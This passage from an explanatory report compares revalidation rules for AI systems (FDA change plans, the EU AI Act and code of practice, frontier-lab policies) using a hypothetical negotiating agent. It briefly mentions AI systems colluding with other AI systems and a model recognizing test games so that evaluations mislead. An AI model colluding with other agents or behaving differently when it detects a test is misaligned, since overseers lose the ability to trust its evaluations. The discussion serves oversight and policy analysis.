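1. A description of each planned change, specific enough for the maker to test it.
2. A protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining method, the tests, the results needed to pass and the way the update will reach users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together.

Suppose a program flags possible strokes on brain scans. The plan might allow the maker to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner, as long as the new version misses no more strokes than the old one on a separate set of test scans. If the new version fails, the maker records the failure and doesn't release that version. Using the program to look for tumors would be outside the plan and would need a new application.

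The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider specified at the first conformity assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

The company with the negotiator could write such a plan for itself. It might allow small edits to the prompt if new games show that cooperation has fallen by less than 5 points, and require a full validation before the agent deals with debtors. The test should require engineers to rule out a 5-point fall, which a small test will usually fail to do. If the rule were only "no statistically significant fall", they could pass by playing too few games. For an unchanged agent to have an 80% chance of passing the 5-point test, they need about 1,040 games with each version.

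Software that reads medical scans is faster to re-test than the negotiator, because whether a stored scan shows a stroke doesn't depend on the software. The maker can check each new version against known diagnoses in an afternoon. A plan for the negotiator can require new games before each change, but proof from real deals will take months, since whether a supplier's deal holds depends on how the agent negotiated it. The plan also covers only changes the company makes, not those that come from a vendor or from suppliers.

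### The rules compared

| Rule | What triggers new work | What the developer must repeat | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Six months, material changes, incidents | Risk assessment, except parts that still apply | Developer, which reports to the AI Office |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Continuous monitoring, substantial modification | Data analysis; conformity assessment after a modification | Provider, with an outside body for some systems |
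| Anthropic, July 2026 | Three to six months, much greater capability or risk | Risk report or analysis of one model | Chief executive and a designated officer |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | New frontier model, significant change in deployment | Capability and safeguard assessments | Company leadership |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | New model, materially better performance | Risk assessment | Company |
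| Illinois, from 2028 | Every year | Audit of compliance and internal controls | Independent auditor |
| FDA change plans | Each planned change | Tests named in the plan | FDA approves the plan, maker applies it |

### Do any of the rules cover cooperation?

The EU code comes closest to requiring a test of cooperation. When developers identify risks, they must consider a list of propensities that may create systemic risk, which includes "colluding" with other AI systems and conflict or poor coordination with them. But the code specifies no test of cooperation and sets no acceptable level. The four risks that every signatory must assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. A model that broke more supply contracts than its predecessor would probably not trigger an update.

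Article 72 of the AI Act requires monitoring of high-risk systems to include, "where relevant", an analysis of how they interact with other AI systems. This could cover an agent that bargains with other agents, but only if its use counts as high-risk.

The code is also the only one of these rules with an explicit standard for whether test results carry over to real use. It requires evaluations to have external validity, which it defines as being calibrated well enough to serve as a proxy for behavior outside the test. A developer may demonstrate this by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world and how varied it is. This documentation is useful evidence, but it is weaker than comparing forecasts with later outcomes. A developer could meet the standard without checking whether models that score well later behave well.

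### Fixed dates or measured triggers?

The best argument for a fixed date is that outsiders can easily tell whether a developer has met it. Anthropic's three-day delay was a minor but clear breach. If the company failed to notice that a model was "significantly more capable", nobody outside it could confidently call that a breach. When a measured change triggers re-testing, a developer that controls the measurement can also avoid the trigger by using a small sample or an insensitive test. Scheduled tests can also find changes that nobody was monitoring.

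Fixed dates have drawbacks, as Anthropic's experience with three-month testing shows. A submission on a draft of the EU code, filed in the German parliament's lobby register as *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, objected that six-monthly assessments of developers' frameworks would divert safety researchers into "producing redundant documentation". It proposed updates only after major shifts in a model's risk profile. The final code requires framework assessments every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework, but keeps the six-month rule for reports on the most capable models. The objection is somewhat persuasive for a model that hasn't changed, which the code now exempts. It is less persuasive for other models, because without regular testing a developer may not notice a shift in the risk profile.

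Measured triggers save money when behavior is stable, and they detect changes sooner than fixed schedules. With weekly games, the CUSUM detector described earlier would detect a 10-point fall in the negotiator's cooperation in about three weeks, while tests every six months would take three months on average.

However, a trigger for re-testing is useful only if its measure is reliable. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. A cooperation rate is much easier to measure. A regulator could require developers to state in advance which games they will use, how many they will play and how large a fall in the cooperation rate would trigger a full assessment. It could also require them to publish the results of null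 tests. These rules would remove most opportunities to manipulate the results, but not the risk that a model recognizes the games.

Fixed dates would still be necessary for revalidation, because a steady cooperation score can't reveal a weaker link to deal-keeping.
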